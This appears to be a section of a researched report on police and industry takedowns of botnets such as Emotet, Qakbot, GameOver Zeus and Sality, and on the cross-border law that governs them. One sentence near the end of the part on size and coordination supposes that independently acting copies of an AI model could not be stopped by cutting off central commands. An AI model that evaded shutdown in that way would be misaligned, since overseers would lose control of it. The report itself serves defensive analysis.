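Sending new code to hundreds of thousands of strangers' computers is risky. Roger Grimes of the security training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that well-meaning people had attempted such clean-ups before and made things worse. A faulty file could crash computers in hospitals or factories. The FBI tested its files beforehand and kept the uninstaller very simple.

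*QakBot Takedown Payload Analysis* (Eckardt, 2023) describes the file used to shut down Qakbot on infected machines. Eckardt's employer, the German security company G DATA, had been tracking Qakbot and received the same file as those machines. The file was a program of about 11 kilobytes, compiled on 16 August, nine days before the operation. It found the internal channel that Qakbot's processes used to exchange messages and sent the shutdown command through it.

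Stopping malware doesn't normally remove it, because it starts again when the computer restarts. But Qakbot, unusually, hid by deleting its file from the disk and removing its startup registry entry while it was running. It restored both only when it detected that the user was shutting down the computer. The FBI's uninstaller stopped Qakbot before it could restore them, so nothing was left to start again.

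Eckardt found two flaws in the file. It needed a Microsoft software component that some older Windows 7 and 8 computers lacked, and it would crash on those machines. It also relied on a command that Qakbot's developers had added only in November 2022, so older versions of the malware returned an error and stayed in place. Eckardt thought neither flaw mattered much, because most people used newer versions of Windows, and a surviving copy of Qakbot could find either no working server or one that the police controlled.

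The bigger limitation was that the uninstaller deliberately removed only Qakbot, so ransomware, password stealers and any other malware that Qakbot had installed stayed on the machine. Criminals could also keep using stolen passwords after the clean-up. The Justice Department recovered more than 6.5 million stolen passwords and other credentials, according to Krebs on Security (2023), and shared them with websites where people could check whether theirs were among them. According to Spamhaus' *Qakbot* (2023), the anti-spam organisation asked email providers to reset the passwords of accounts that Qakbot had used to spread itself.

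The Qakbot uninstaller removed the malware at once, whereas the Emotet police file removed it three months after the takedown. This timing was the new part, although Spamhaus described the uninstaller itself as a novel difference from the Emotet takedown. The FBI could probably remove Qakbot immediately because it already had a copy of the operators' database of victims. The Shadowserver Foundation (2023), a non-profit that warns network owners about infections, noted that the usual method of finding victims through a sinkhole would not work once the malware was deleted. It sent out reports based on the database instead.

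### How many machines did the police clean?

Police press releases lead with the number of machines that investigators identified. The number they cleaned was much smaller in both operations.

| Botnet | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | about 1.6 million | computers that appeared infected at some point between April 2020 and January 2021 | Newman |
| Emotet | more than 50,000 | systems redirected to police servers, as announced in mid-April 2021 | SearchSecurity |
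| Qakbot | more than 700,000 | infections in the operators' database, July 2019 to August 2023 | Shadowserver Foundation |
| Qakbot | tens of thousands | computers from which police removed the malware | Krebs on Security |

The Emotet systems redirected to police servers amount to about 3% of those identified. The share was similar in the United States, where the FBI identified more than 45,000 infected computers but only about 2,000 had received the police file by 19 February 2021, more than three weeks after the takedown. Newman asked the court for two more weeks because thousands of known victims had not yet received the file.

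The low share doesn't mean that the update failed on 97% of machines, because the 1.6 million built up over almost ten months and many owners would have cleaned or replaced their computers in that time. Investigators also counted internet addresses, and a single computer can use several. But some infected machines were probably switched off or had lost contact with the botnet, so the police file couldn't reach them. SecurityWeek reported that roughly a million computers were getting rid of Emotet in April, which looks like an estimate of the botnet's earlier size. The BKA's figure of 50,000 is better evidence because the agency could count the machines that contacted its servers.

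Qakbot's figure of 700,000 is also a cumulative total, but sources give different periods for it. The FBI affidavit describes about 700,000 computers with an active infection between September 2022 and June 2023. About 200,000 of them appeared to be in the United States and still infected. Shadowserver's dates for the database begin more than three years earlier. CISA and the FBI wrote that thousands of computers were infected at any given time, which suggests that the botnet was much smaller on the day of the takeover. Secureworks had earlier seen 10,000 infected machines connect to a single Qakbot control server over four months.

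Within days, a takeover can reach a large share of the infected machines that are online and checking in, without anyone visiting them. Machines that are offline keep the malware until they reconnect or someone cleans them by hand.

### How both botnets came back

Emotet was inactive for nine and a half months. On 14 November 2021, researchers at G DATA noticed that computers infected with another botnet, Trickbot, were downloading a new version of Emotet. Trickbot was being used to rebuild the Emotet botnet. Trickbot's operators had been among Emotet's customers, and Emotet had previously installed their malware on many victims' machines.

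The January operation had left this route open because the police file removed only Emotet, not any copies of Trickbot that Emotet had installed. Microsoft and US Cyber Command had both attacked Trickbot in October 2020, but Krebs on Security noted the day after the Emotet takedown that neither had fully dismantled it.

By March 2022, Black Lotus Labs had counted about 130,000 machines in 179 countries in the new Emotet botnet. The earlier investigation had counted 1.6 million, but over more than twice as many months. Emotet stopped sending spam in July 2022. It resumed in November with hundreds of thousands of emails a day, but stopped again within weeks. Its last well-documented campaign ran in the spring of 2023.

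Qakbot returned faster but on a much smaller scale. On 11 December 2023, three and a half months after the takeover, Microsoft saw a new version in emails that impersonated the US tax authority. Microsoft described the campaign, which targeted the hospitality industry, as low in volume. Sandra Joyce of the security company Mandiant had told Computer Weekly in August that such groups "will recover and they will be back", although she thought there was a moral obligation to disrupt them anyway.

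A US grand jury indicted Qakbot's alleged leader, Rustam Gallyamov, a Russian living in Moscow, on 2 May 2025, and prosecutors announced the charges on 22 May. They filed a complaint the same day to forfeit assets seized from the botnet's operators, according to the US Department of Justice's *Resources for Victims of the Qakbot Malware*. That month, police in several countries included Qakbot among the targets of Operation Endgame 2.0, a joint action against several malware loaders. The wider operation identified 37 suspects and produced 20 international arrest warrants, according to Euro Security's *BKA* (2025).

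Neither botnet is publicly known to have regained its former size. Qakbot's code still exists. Security companies still publish advice on removing it, but this is weak evidence of new attacks because such advice often stays online long after the malware has become rare.

### Would arrests have prevented the returns?

Emotet and Qakbot probably both returned because their leaders were still free. KION, an American broadcaster, similarly concluded from court records in the Emotet case that hackers who escape arrest can sometimes recover from a seizure and rebuild. Ukrainian police had tracked down people who maintained Emotet's infrastructure, but the core group was probably in Russia. When the Justice Department announced the Qakbot takedown, it declined to say whether it had arrested anyone. Qakbot's alleged leader was still in Russia when prosecutors charged him almost two years later.

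Both groups therefore kept their code, their contacts and most of the people who knew how to run a botnet. The Emotet case also suggests that it matters whom the police arrest, because someone who keeps servers running is easier to replace than someone who writes the malware or brings in customers.

The lack of arrests doesn't explain why Emotet recovered more strongly than Qakbot. If it were the main reason the botnets recovered, Qakbot should have done at least as well, since its leadership was apparently intact. Qakbot did come back sooner, but its first known campaign was small, while Emotet infected roughly 130,000 machines within four months.

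Emotet's access to Trickbot is a better explanation for the difference. Its operators could install their malware on computers that a partner already controlled, so they didn't have to start again with spam. There is no public evidence that Qakbot had a partner who offered help on that scale. Its customers also had other suppliers. Rand predicted in *Global coalition of law enforcement agencies take down Qbot* that the ransomware gangs and the criminals who spread Qakbot would switch to other malware, and every month offline gave them more reason to do so. Losing the money police seized may also have slowed rebuilding, though the group's past earnings suggest it could still afford servers.

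CyberBunker stayed closed, but it is only a rough comparison. Police arrested its leaders and seized its only building, so we can't tell which loss did more to keep it closed.

Arrests would probably have made Emotet and Qakbot less likely to return, because the original operators seem to have been behind both returns. They might also have prevented the later attacks that US prosecutors attribute to Qakbot's alleged leader, which didn't use a botnet. But they would not have removed Trickbot from the victims' computers.

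## What if there is no central server to seize?

Police disabled Emotet and Qakbot by capturing the servers and relays that sent every infected machine its orders. Peer-to-peer botnets have no such layer, so seizing any one machine achieves almost nothing. Security researchers and police have still disabled several of these networks by joining as fake members and spreading false addresses until the real members could reach only a sinkhole, a server controlled by the defenders.

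Disabling a botnet that has no central server takes a lot of preparation and usually leaves the malware on the victims' computers. Some far larger botnets were easier to shut down because their millions of devices all received commands from a small set of servers.

### How infected machines find one another

Each machine in a peer-to-peer botnet keeps a peer list of the addresses of some other infected machines. The machine contacts them regularly, drops those that have stopped answering and asks the others for new addresses. The operator sends a command to a few machines, and their neighbours pick it up the next time they check in.

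Suppose an operator gives a command to only one machine, and the number of machines with the command doubles at every check. If machines check every 40 minutes, as those in the botnet Sality do, more than 16,000 have the command after 14 checks, or a little over nine hours. Even if police had removed half of the network that morning, most of the other half would probably have received the command by the next day.

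Many infected machines sit behind a firewall or home router that blocks incoming connections, so they must start any contact with other machines themselves. *SoK*, a study by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues of all the peer-to-peer botnets active in November 2012, found that 60% to 87% of the machines it listed were in this position, which leaves a reachable minority to keep each network connected.

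Peer-to-peer botnets are also hard to measure. Researchers ran a program that followed the peer lists of the larger of two Sality networks, and it found about 22,000 addresses in a day. A fake peer they planted, which waited for infected machines to contact it, recorded about 912,000.

### How defenders get onto the peer lists

Rossow and colleagues identified two weaknesses that all these botnets share. Their machines have to cooperate with unknown machines, and they can't reliably verify the identity of those machines, because that would require the kind of central authority the design is meant to avoid. A defender who has worked out the botnet's protocol can therefore join it.

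The defenders first add their sinkholes' addresses to as many peer lists as possible. Then they delete or overwrite the real addresses, so that infected machines can no longer reach one another. They also have to block any backup channel, because some botnets switch to another way of finding the operator when they lose contact with their peers.

Isolating only part of the network doesn't work well. When the researchers isolated single machines as a test, those that accepted incoming connections soon recovered, because other infected machines still had their addresses and contacted them again. Machines behind firewalls could stay isolated indefinitely if they had no backup channel.

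A sinkhole also can't normally order a machine to delete its malware. By 2012 the operators of every active peer-to-peer botnet signed their commands with a secret cryptographic key, and infected machines rejected commands without a valid signature. Defenders could change which computers a machine connected to, but they couldn't send it new commands without the key. The FBI was able to send commands to Qakbot machines after it obtained that botnet's keys.

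The sinkholes also have to stay online. If they stopped responding, machines in Kelihos, a spam botnet, would try to reach their operator through a backup channel. Researchers sinkholed the first two versions of Kelihos in September 2011 and March 2012, but a third version with much the same design was running by November 2012.

### GameOver Zeus, 2014

Zeus was a family of malware that stole banking passwords. Its early versions used central servers, which security companies routinely tracked and blocked. *Highly resilient peer-to-peer botnets are here*, by Andriesse, Rossow and colleagues, reports that a peer-to-peer version appeared in September 2011, apparently in response. This version became known as GameOver Zeus.

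In March 2012 Microsoft won a court order to seize 147 domains and some servers that Zeus and two other malware families used. The seizure had no effect on the new peer-to-peer version of Zeus, according to the security company Sophos.

GameOver Zeus also had a backup channel. A formula in the malware generated 1,000 domain names a week, and the operators, who knew the formula, could register any of them in advance. A machine that had received no update for seven days would try some built-in addresses and then these names. Rossow and colleagues had concluded that sinkholing would work only temporarily as long as this backup remained.

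The operators still had ordinary servers behind the peer network. *Gameover Zeus*, by Sandee, Werner and Peterson, describes an expensive bulletproof host that reserved machines for the operators and could supply a new address in two business days.

The US Department of Justice began its operation on 30 May 2014 with a federal court's permission. Police from 11 other countries took part, according to the department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*, and the security companies Dell SecureWorks and CrowdStrike gave technical help.

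CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) explains how the partners attacked all three parts of the system at once. They worked out the formula and sinkholed the domain names it would produce. They spread their own peer list through the network, which locked the infected machines into the sinkhole. They also took the operators' servers offline so that the operators couldn't fight back in the first few hours.

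The Gameover Zeus disruption worked very well. In July the Justice Department told the court that "all or nearly all" of the active infected computers were communicating only with its substitute server. But the number of infected computers had fallen by just 31%, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. CRN's *DOJ*, a trade-press report, gives the counts as 200,407 in early June and 137,863 on 7 July.

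Other estimates of the botnet's size are much higher. The Justice Department cited 500,000 to 1 million computers when it announced the operation, and CrowdStrike counted more than 2 million. The figure of about 200,000 is probably the number seen over a short period, since Rossow and colleagues recorded about 193,000 Zeus addresses in a single day in 2012. The 200,000 figure is the best one for judging the clean-up, because the department used the same sinkhole to measure the change.

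After five weeks, nearly 138,000 machines still had the malware, but its operators no longer controlled them. Prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian they described as an administrator of the botnet, but announced no arrest.

### Sality, 2026

Sality first appeared in 2003 and had a peer-to-peer version by 2008. It was purely a loader, a program that installs other malware. In its last eight years it mainly installed EggJagger, which replaces cryptocurrency addresses the victim copies with the operator's own. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) estimates that EggJagger stole at least $150,000.

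Machines in the Sality botnet regularly check their peers and raise the reputation of those that answer. Peers that don't answer lose reputation and eventually drop off the list. In 2012 Rossow and colleagues built up a good reputation for their own sinkholes, but they struggled to remove real peers that also had one. They found one weakness, but it could be exploited only on reachable machines, and they judged the design "extremely resilient to sinkholing".

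One of the researchers behind that judgement, Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike, was still working on Sality 14 years later. On 31 August 2026 CrowdStrike sinkholed the botnet with US authorities, the Shadowserver Foundation, and police in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. Werner called it the company's most complex botnet takeover, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*.

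CrowdStrike used the regular checks to invalidate the entries for real peers in the machines' peer lists, then filled the emptied lists with sinkholes. It started with the reachable machines that held the network together, which it calls super peers. It had to wait for machines behind firewalls to contact a sinkhole, which then wiped their lists.

The operator had no easy way to fix the flaw. Sality spreads by attaching itself to program files, so an improved version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files, which would have split the botnet instead of upgrading it.

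Sality had no backup command channel of its own, but the malware it had already installed might have provided one. Infected machines also held lists of web addresses for downloading more files. US authorities therefore seized some of the domains involved, and their European partners acted against others, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

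CrowdStrike reports that all infected machines now contact its sinkholes. That may be nearly true, but a sinkhole can't detect infected machines that never contact it.

By then, the botnet had also shrunk from its peak of about a million machines to just over 15,000 that the operator could still reach, by CrowdStrike's count. The operation is good evidence that defenders can beat a reputation system, but weaker evidence that they could have done so at the botnet's peak.

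Nobody announced an arrest, and CrowdStrike believes the operator is in Bashkortostan, a region of Russia. The malware that Sality had installed kept running. EggJagger can presumably keep redirecting payments, because it doesn't need a new command for each theft. Sality's own code could also keep copying itself to new files, as it had always done without the operator's help.

### Millions of household devices, a few servers

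The botnets Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad consisted mostly of household devices such as routers, webcams and video recorders. Together they had infected more than 3 million devices by March 2026, about 200 times as many as Sality had at the end. Their operators sold attacks that knock a website or network offline by flooding it with traffic, and some of these attacks were the largest on record.

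All four botnets depended on command-and-control servers. On 19 March, US agents seized domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure while police in Canada and Germany acted against the alleged operators, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026).

Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* (2026) gives an unusually precise account of the effect, because the security company had been recording Aisuru's commands since February. Infected devices looked up a domain name whose records contained the encoded addresses of the current servers. Only one such domain was in active use at a time. Before the takedown, the operators issued about 1,559 attack commands a day. The number fell to zero overnight, and Bitsight saw no further attack commands for three weeks.

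But the domain ended in .su, and the US warrants covered domains registered in the United States. The domain kept giving out server addresses until about 27 March, when its registrar's suspension took effect. In the week of 24 March, the operators tried 123 new server addresses. They may have used the delay to move some devices to another domain, but Bitsight couldn't see whether they did.

Aisuru returned on 15 April with a new version of the malware and a new domain. It averaged 521 attack commands a day, about a third of the earlier rate, and mostly ran on a single active server. By late June its operators were also installing a program that looks up server addresses on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that no domain registrar can edit. Police could still seize the servers at those addresses.

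It is less clear whether KimWolf is still active. Nokia's *One year later* (2026), based on a June talk by Nokia specialists and the US internet provider Comcast, describes it as no longer active. But Bitsight recorded KimWolf instructing devices to scan their local networks in June and July. Both could be right if the operators had stopped launching attacks but kept the devices for other uses. Police in Ottawa have since arrested an alleged administrator, according to Alaska Native News.

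The devices were still easy to infect. KimWolf had spread through a flaw in software that rents out home internet connections. The flaw let it reach devices behind the household's router. The security firm Synthient disclosed the flaw in January 2026, which slowed KimWolf somewhat, but other botnets copied the technique and competed for the same devices (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). By June, Nokia was tracking more than 20 successors. Their attacks typically used 20,000 to 30,000 devices, whereas attacks before the takedown had used hundreds of thousands.

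Dutch police dealt with an even larger botnet in the spring of 2026. After a security researcher reported it to the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), investigators found at least 17 million infected devices, including computers, tablets and phones. The 200 servers that controlled them were all in the Netherlands. Police seized several as evidence, and the hosting company took the botnet offline (NCSC, 2026). NL Times' *NCSC and Dutch police disrupt global botnet controlled via Netherlands-based servers* (2026) identifies the network as Asocks.

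Each of those servers controlled about 85,000 devices on average. That was efficient for the operator, but it also let a single hosting company disconnect all 17 million devices.

### How many devices did anyone clean?

A machine cut off from its operator still has the malware, and a cleaned machine can be reinfected if the original flaw is still there.

| Network | Infected machines | Cut off | Cleaned | Source |
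|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus | 200,407 in early June 2014 | all or nearly all active machines | about 62,500 by 7 July | U.S. Department of Justice, CRN |
| Sality | more than 15,000 | all, by the company's account | no published figure | CrowdStrike |
| Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad | more than 3 million | Aisuru for about three weeks, others unclear | no published figure | U.S. Department of Justice, Bitsight |
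| Dutch network | at least 17 million | the whole network, when the host took it offline | no published figure | NCSC |

GameOver Zeus is the only one of these cases with a measured clean-up, which victims and their internet providers carried out. The 62,500 figure is the net change in infected machines, so it leaves out any clean-ups that were offset by new infections.

The household devices show no sign of a comparable clean-up. Nokia found that most of the compromised devices stayed compromised, often because other attackers had installed their own backdoors. Few people would notice that a camera or digital photo frame was infected, let alone know how to fix it.

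Internet providers can also cut devices off by blocking traffic to known command-and-control servers. When one Latin American provider started doing this in May 2026, the attack traffic leaving its network dropped at once. Nokia, which sells such filtering, acknowledges that the devices stay infected. The method suits centrally controlled botnets because providers have a short list of addresses to block. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the addresses belong to other victims and keep changing.

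### Does size matter less than coordination?

These cases suggest that a botnet's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to shut down. The Dutch network had about a thousand times as many devices as Sality, but one hosting company could switch it off, while shutting down Sality took CrowdStrike's most complex operation.

That comparison is a little unfair, because the Dutch servers were also in a country whose police wanted to act. The two forms of Zeus are a better comparison because they came from the same family of malware. Microsoft's seizure had no effect on the form that no longer relied on central servers.

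Peer-to-peer botnets of similar size can differ greatly in how hard they are to disrupt. In 2012, ZeroAccess and Sality each had infected machines at more than a million IP addresses a day. Machines in the newer version of ZeroAccess accepted peer lists they hadn't requested, so Rossow and colleagues found it almost trivial to feed them false ones. Sality's reputation system made its machines much harder to isolate.

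A botnet's size matters more after the shutdown, because somebody has to clean or replace each device, and the next operator can use any that are left vulnerable. Central control also makes rebuilding easy for an operator who can reach or reinfect the devices. Aisuru, for example, came back with a new domain and roughly one server at a time.

Coordination matters this much only because most botnet machines wait for commands. Cutting off those commands doesn't stop work the machines can do alone, such as EggJagger's thefts, and it might be equally ineffective against copies of an AI model that could each act independently.

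## How do police act across borders?

Police can seize a server only in their own country. If the server is abroad, they have to ask the authorities there to seize it, and the request can stall at several points. Prosecutors now have faster ways to get evidence from other countries, especially inside the EU, but the law on disabling or cleaning computers abroad is much less developed. In practice, police who do this rely on national laws that don't apply abroad and on other governments' willingness to tolerate it.

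### From the prosecutor to the data centre

The German investigation of Emotet started with a server in Brazil. Bertram (2022), in *Gefangen im Netz?*, describes the case from inside the Frankfurt prosecutors' office that ran it. Anyone could read the Brazilian server's log files, so investigators could study them without waiting for Brazil's help. The logs pointed to a machine in Germany, which the prosecutors could monitor under German law. That machine yielded no useful leads, but police analysis of the malware did, and the investigators went on to monitor many more servers.

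Some of the leads ended in the Netherlands, Lithuania and Ukraine, where German officers had no authority. Ukraine is outside the EU, so German prosecutors who want a server there need mutual legal assistance. A request normally goes through six stages:

1. The prosecutor writes a request that identifies the server, describes the crime and explains what the other state should do. A translator puts it into that state's language.
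2. A central authority, usually the justice ministry, sends the request to its counterpart abroad.
3. The counterpart checks the request against the treaty and its own law. It may refuse if the conduct isn't a crime there or if helping would harm its national interests.
4. A local prosecutor takes over and, where local law requires it, asks a judge for an order.
5. Local police take the order to the data centre and copy the drives or remove the machine.
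6. The evidence travels back to the prosecutor, sometimes after a local court has reviewed the transfer.

The request may go to the wrong country. CyberBunker's internet addresses, for example, led to a Dutch letterbox company while its servers were in Germany. The receiving state may want more proof than investigators can offer before seeing the server's contents. The hosting company may warn its customer, or the customer may have moved to another server by the time police arrive.

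In the Emotet case, the partner countries' laws also allowed different measures, which Bertram lists among the main challenges. German prosecutors might request something the other country's police had no power to do, so the Frankfurt prosecutors drafted their requests with colleagues in the three receiving countries.

The prosecutors had a similar problem at home, because a seizure order normally names a particular object and Emotet's servers kept changing. They obtained what Bertram calls a "hybrid" order, which combined seizure with technical measures for redirecting traffic and also covered systems that investigators had not yet discovered. Otherwise, they would presumably have needed a new order every time the operators added a server.

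### Faster routes inside the EU

Between EU members other than Denmark and Ireland, a prosecutor can send a European Investigation Order straight to the other country's judicial authorities, without going through either country's ministry. Those authorities have 30 days to decide whether to accept it and another 90 to carry it out, and they can refuse only on limited grounds. If evidence might disappear, they should decide within 24 hours where practicable.

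For a longer investigation, two or more countries can sign an agreement to form a joint investigation team with a set purpose and time limit. Suppose German and Dutch police form one, and a German member wants to search a data centre in Rotterdam. Germany does not have to send a formal request. A Dutch member applies for whatever authorisation Dutch law requires, and the search still needs Dutch officers, but the whole team can use the evidence. If the team needs evidence from a country outside it, prosecutors still have to send a formal request.

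France and the Netherlands used a joint team against EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals. Police took control of its servers in France in 2020 and used them to collect messages from phones in many countries.

The EU's two main agencies in this field can't order a takedown. Europol, the police agency, analyses data and gives national investigators a place to work together. But the EU treaties leave searches, arrests and other coercive measures entirely to national authorities, and Europol needs a country's agreement before it takes part in an operation there. Eurojust, which brings together prosecutors and judges from the member states, helps them agree on who will investigate what and when they will act.

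Before the Emotet takedown, Eurojust organised regular conferences, attended by Europol, where police and prosecutors worked out a common strategy. The countries also agreed in advance on a code governing how they could share one another's data. Because of Covid-19 restrictions, the agencies ran the day of action from operations centres with some investigators on site and others on video calls.

Police seized servers in eight countries, according to Bertram. If one of the eight had not been ready, neither agency could have forced it to act, and the others would have had to postpone the operation or go ahead without that country.

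### Changing software on private computers

Deleting malware means changing a victim's computer, often before the owner knows about the infection. Police need a legal basis for this even in their own country.

Until December 2016, a US judge could usually issue a search warrant only for property in the judge's own district. The United States has 94 federal districts, so a nationwide botnet might have required 94 applications. An amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure now lets a single judge authorise remote searches in other districts if someone has used technology to conceal the computer's location, or if the case involves hacked computers in at least five districts, as any large botnet does. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to give the owners a copy of the warrant, electronically if necessary.

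The amendment settled which judge can sign the warrant. The rule covers only searching computers and seizing or copying information, so the amendment did not create a separate power to delete anything. Prosecutors have argued that they can seize malware and that removing it is a way of seizing it.

US authorities used to be more cautious. When the FBI took over Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking details, in 2011, a civil court order allowed it to send the malware a stop command, but it asked owners for written consent before deleting the malware from their computers. In the 2023 Qakbot operation, the FBI deleted the malware without asking first. The US Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* stresses that the operation was limited to what Qakbot's operators had installed and did not touch the computer owners' information. This limit makes the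 seizure argument more plausible, because it would be much harder to argue that police were "seizing" something if they installed a security update to prevent reinfection.

Dutch law is more explicit. Since March 2019, it has allowed police with a judge's authorisation to break into a computer that a suspect uses and, in serious cases, make data on it inaccessible. Bertram mentions this "legal hacking" law as the Dutch basis for measures in the Emotet operation.

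Germany had no equivalent law at the time. Besides the hybrid order, prosecutors relied on the idea that a power to seize something includes the power to do what the seizure requires. *Emotet-Takedown*, an article on the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, argues that the BKA probably exceeded its powers and that the operation needed a legal review despite its success. The objection has some force, because a seizure normally takes something away, while here the police put new code on victims' computers and left it there for three months.

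German lawmakers have given police explicit powers to act against dangerous computer systems. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, adopted the law in November 2026, according to *Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence* (2026). dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026) reports that the upper house had approved it by 20 November. The government's June bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), sets out three main powers for the BKA and the Federal Police: to forbid someone to operate a dangerous computer system, to redirect or block its traffic, and to read, delete or alter data connected with an attack. These powers are meant to avert danger, so police would no longer have to justify disabling a system as a way of collecting evidence.

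The bill's rules for the Federal Police are stricter for private devices that could reveal a lot about a person's life. If officers break into one without consent and could collect data from it, they must have a court order and there must be an urgent danger, for example to the security of the state, to someone's life or to the computers of a large number of people. A big botnet would probably pose the last kind of danger. In an emergency, a senior official can give the order, but it lapses unless a court confirms it within three days. Officers must restrict their changes to attack data and reverse them afterwards, as far as technically possible.

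Internet providers would have to cooperate immediately. A provider that defied an order to redirect or block traffic could face a fine of up to 500,000 euros. The government estimated that the BKA would need 264 more staff and about 39 million euros a year, so the agency will probably take some time to make full use of the law.

### Computers in countries that gave no consent

Qakbot had recently had relays in 63 countries, at least 56 of which were not among the seven announced partners in the takedown. About 500,000 of the infected computers that the FBI identified were outside the United States. According to the US Department of Justice, the FBI used its servers to instruct computers "in the United States and elsewhere" to download the uninstaller. The department's announcement gives no legal basis for doing this to computers outside the United States.

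Rule 41 doesn't provide a legal basis for acting on computers abroad. US courts presume that an American law applies only within the country unless its text clearly indicates otherwise, and the amendment to Rule 41 does not mention foreign computers. Some of the 56 governments may have agreed privately, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

International law generally forbids a state from using police powers on another state's territory without permission. The main cybercrime treaty, the Budapest Convention of 2001, had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The convention lets police read publicly available data abroad without that permission, and obtain other data if a person with the right to disclose it agrees. Neither exception lets police delete files from a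 computer abroad.

Governments sometimes object when foreign police access computers in their territory. In 2000 FBI agents used two Russian suspects' passwords to copy data from computers in Russia. Two years later, Russia's security service opened a criminal case against one of the agents for hacking.

In the EU, police who hack a phone in another member state to intercept communications must notify that state, which has 96 hours to object. The EU's highest court applied this rule to the EncroChat case in 2024. A similar rule might work for removing malware, but the ruling covers only interception.

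Germany's draft cyber defense law covered systems outside the country, according to Digital Watch's *Germany approves draft law expanding cyber defense powers for federal authorities*. Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt argued that it doesn't matter who is behind a dangerous server. In heise online's *Permission for Hackback*, he makes a comparison with luggage, saying "If an unattended suitcase poses a threat, we intervene", and adds that the authorities don't first find out who owns it. Daniela Ludwig, a junior minister in his department, said purely preventive measures were no longer enough, according to Schebitz's *Aktive Cyberabwehr* (2026).

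There are also practical reasons for acting without permission. Police may not know where an infected computer is until it contacts their server. Asking dozens of governments would take time, and each one could leak the plan to the operators. Meanwhile, the malware can keep harming the computer's owner, who would presumably want it removed. When the Dutch government proposed its hacking law, it took the middle position that police could go ahead if they couldn't reasonably establish where a computer was, but had to ask for assistance once they knew it was in another country.

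Opponents point out that a dangerous machine often belongs to a victim. A motion in the Bundestag warned that German police could, without telling the people affected, shut down hijacked systems that provide essential services. It also objected that breaking into computers can require police to keep software flaws secret, which leaves everyone else exposed. Herpig, a cybersecurity researcher at the think tank interface, wanted the government to spell out the risks, including unintended damage and the spread of the tools police use, before it expanded police powers.

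Dobrindt's suitcase analogy doesn't settle whether police may act alone across borders, because German officers who heard about a suspicious suitcase in a Polish railway station would call the Polish police. Any right to act alone would also belong to other governments, some of which define harmful software very broadly. Few European governments would accept Russian police deleting files from computers in Berlin on the grounds that the files were dangerous under Russian law.

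Supporters of letting German police stop attacks from infrastructure abroad disagree about whether this requires a constitutional amendment. BDK (2025), a union of German detectives, thinks it does, while Dobrindt doesn't. The Bundestag's research service (2026) has examined how cross-border measures relate to the constitution's ban on acts that disturb the peace between nations. Even if German law authorises officers to take such measures, it can't provide another country's consent.

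The case for acting without consent seems fairly good when an infected computer contacts a server that police have captured, police remove only the malware, and they promptly inform the other country. The case is much weaker when police have to break into a computer that never contacted them. No government seems to have protested publicly about the Emotet or Qakbot clean-ups, which suggests that states tolerate the first kind of action. They might react differently if a foreign agency switched off a working data centre.

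### What companies contribute

Police rely on private companies for much of what they know about a botnet. Team Cymru (2026), the security firm that mapped DanaBot's servers, gets data from more than 700 internet providers. The data are mostly traffic summaries, which show what addresses communicated and when, but not what they sent. Investigators can use these summaries to trace a botnet's traffic from its relays to the servers behind them.

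Companies usually share such data voluntarily, within the limits of privacy law and their contracts with customers. Team Cymru attributes operations like the March 2026 action against Aisuru and three other botnets to years of trust-based sharing "outside of contracts". This account also promotes Team Cymru, but it is consistent with the long list of partners, which includes Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare, Lumen and Nokia. The German authorities made a more formal arrangement for Emotet by appointing private specialists as experts in the criminal case.

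A registrar can suspend a domain name under its contract with the customer. If it refuses, a court can order the suspension, and the request doesn't have to come from the police. Microsoft got its 2012 order against the Zeus domains by suing the unnamed operators in civil court. But a court order binds only companies within the court's jurisdiction, which is why Aisuru's .su domain outlasted the US seizures. The German bill would also let the federal cybersecurity agency issue orders to domain registries and registrars.

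To warn victims, police mostly need contacts they don't have. In the Qakbot case, the FBI warned victims with help from partners including Microsoft, the Shadowserver Foundation and the password-checking site Have I Been Pwned. Germany's bill would require online services to pass on the cybersecurity agency's warnings to affected customers, as telecoms companies already must.

A hosting company can choose to disconnect its own customer in minutes, faster than any treaty procedure. But in most countries, it would commit a crime by breaking into someone else's computer to delete malware. Companies can therefore do a lot to isolate a botnet, but cleaning infected computers remotely usually requires police involvement or the owner's permission.

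### Do the newer treaties and EU rules help?

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark. A prosecutor can send an order directly to an online service provider in another EU country, and the provider must hand over the data within 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency. A second type of order requires the provider to preserve data for 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*. The providers covered include hosting companies and domain registrars, according to *EU E-Evidence Regulation Now Fully in Force*. The rules apply wherever they store the data.

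IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares the 10 days with a current average of 120. The improvement is real, but the 120 days may be a maximum rather than an average, because it is also the combined legal limit for a European Investigation Order.

By late July, only 11 member states had passed the national laws that accompany the new system, ComplexDiscovery reports. The Netherlands, which had hosted two of Emotet's three main servers, still had significant gaps on the system's first day, according to Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026).

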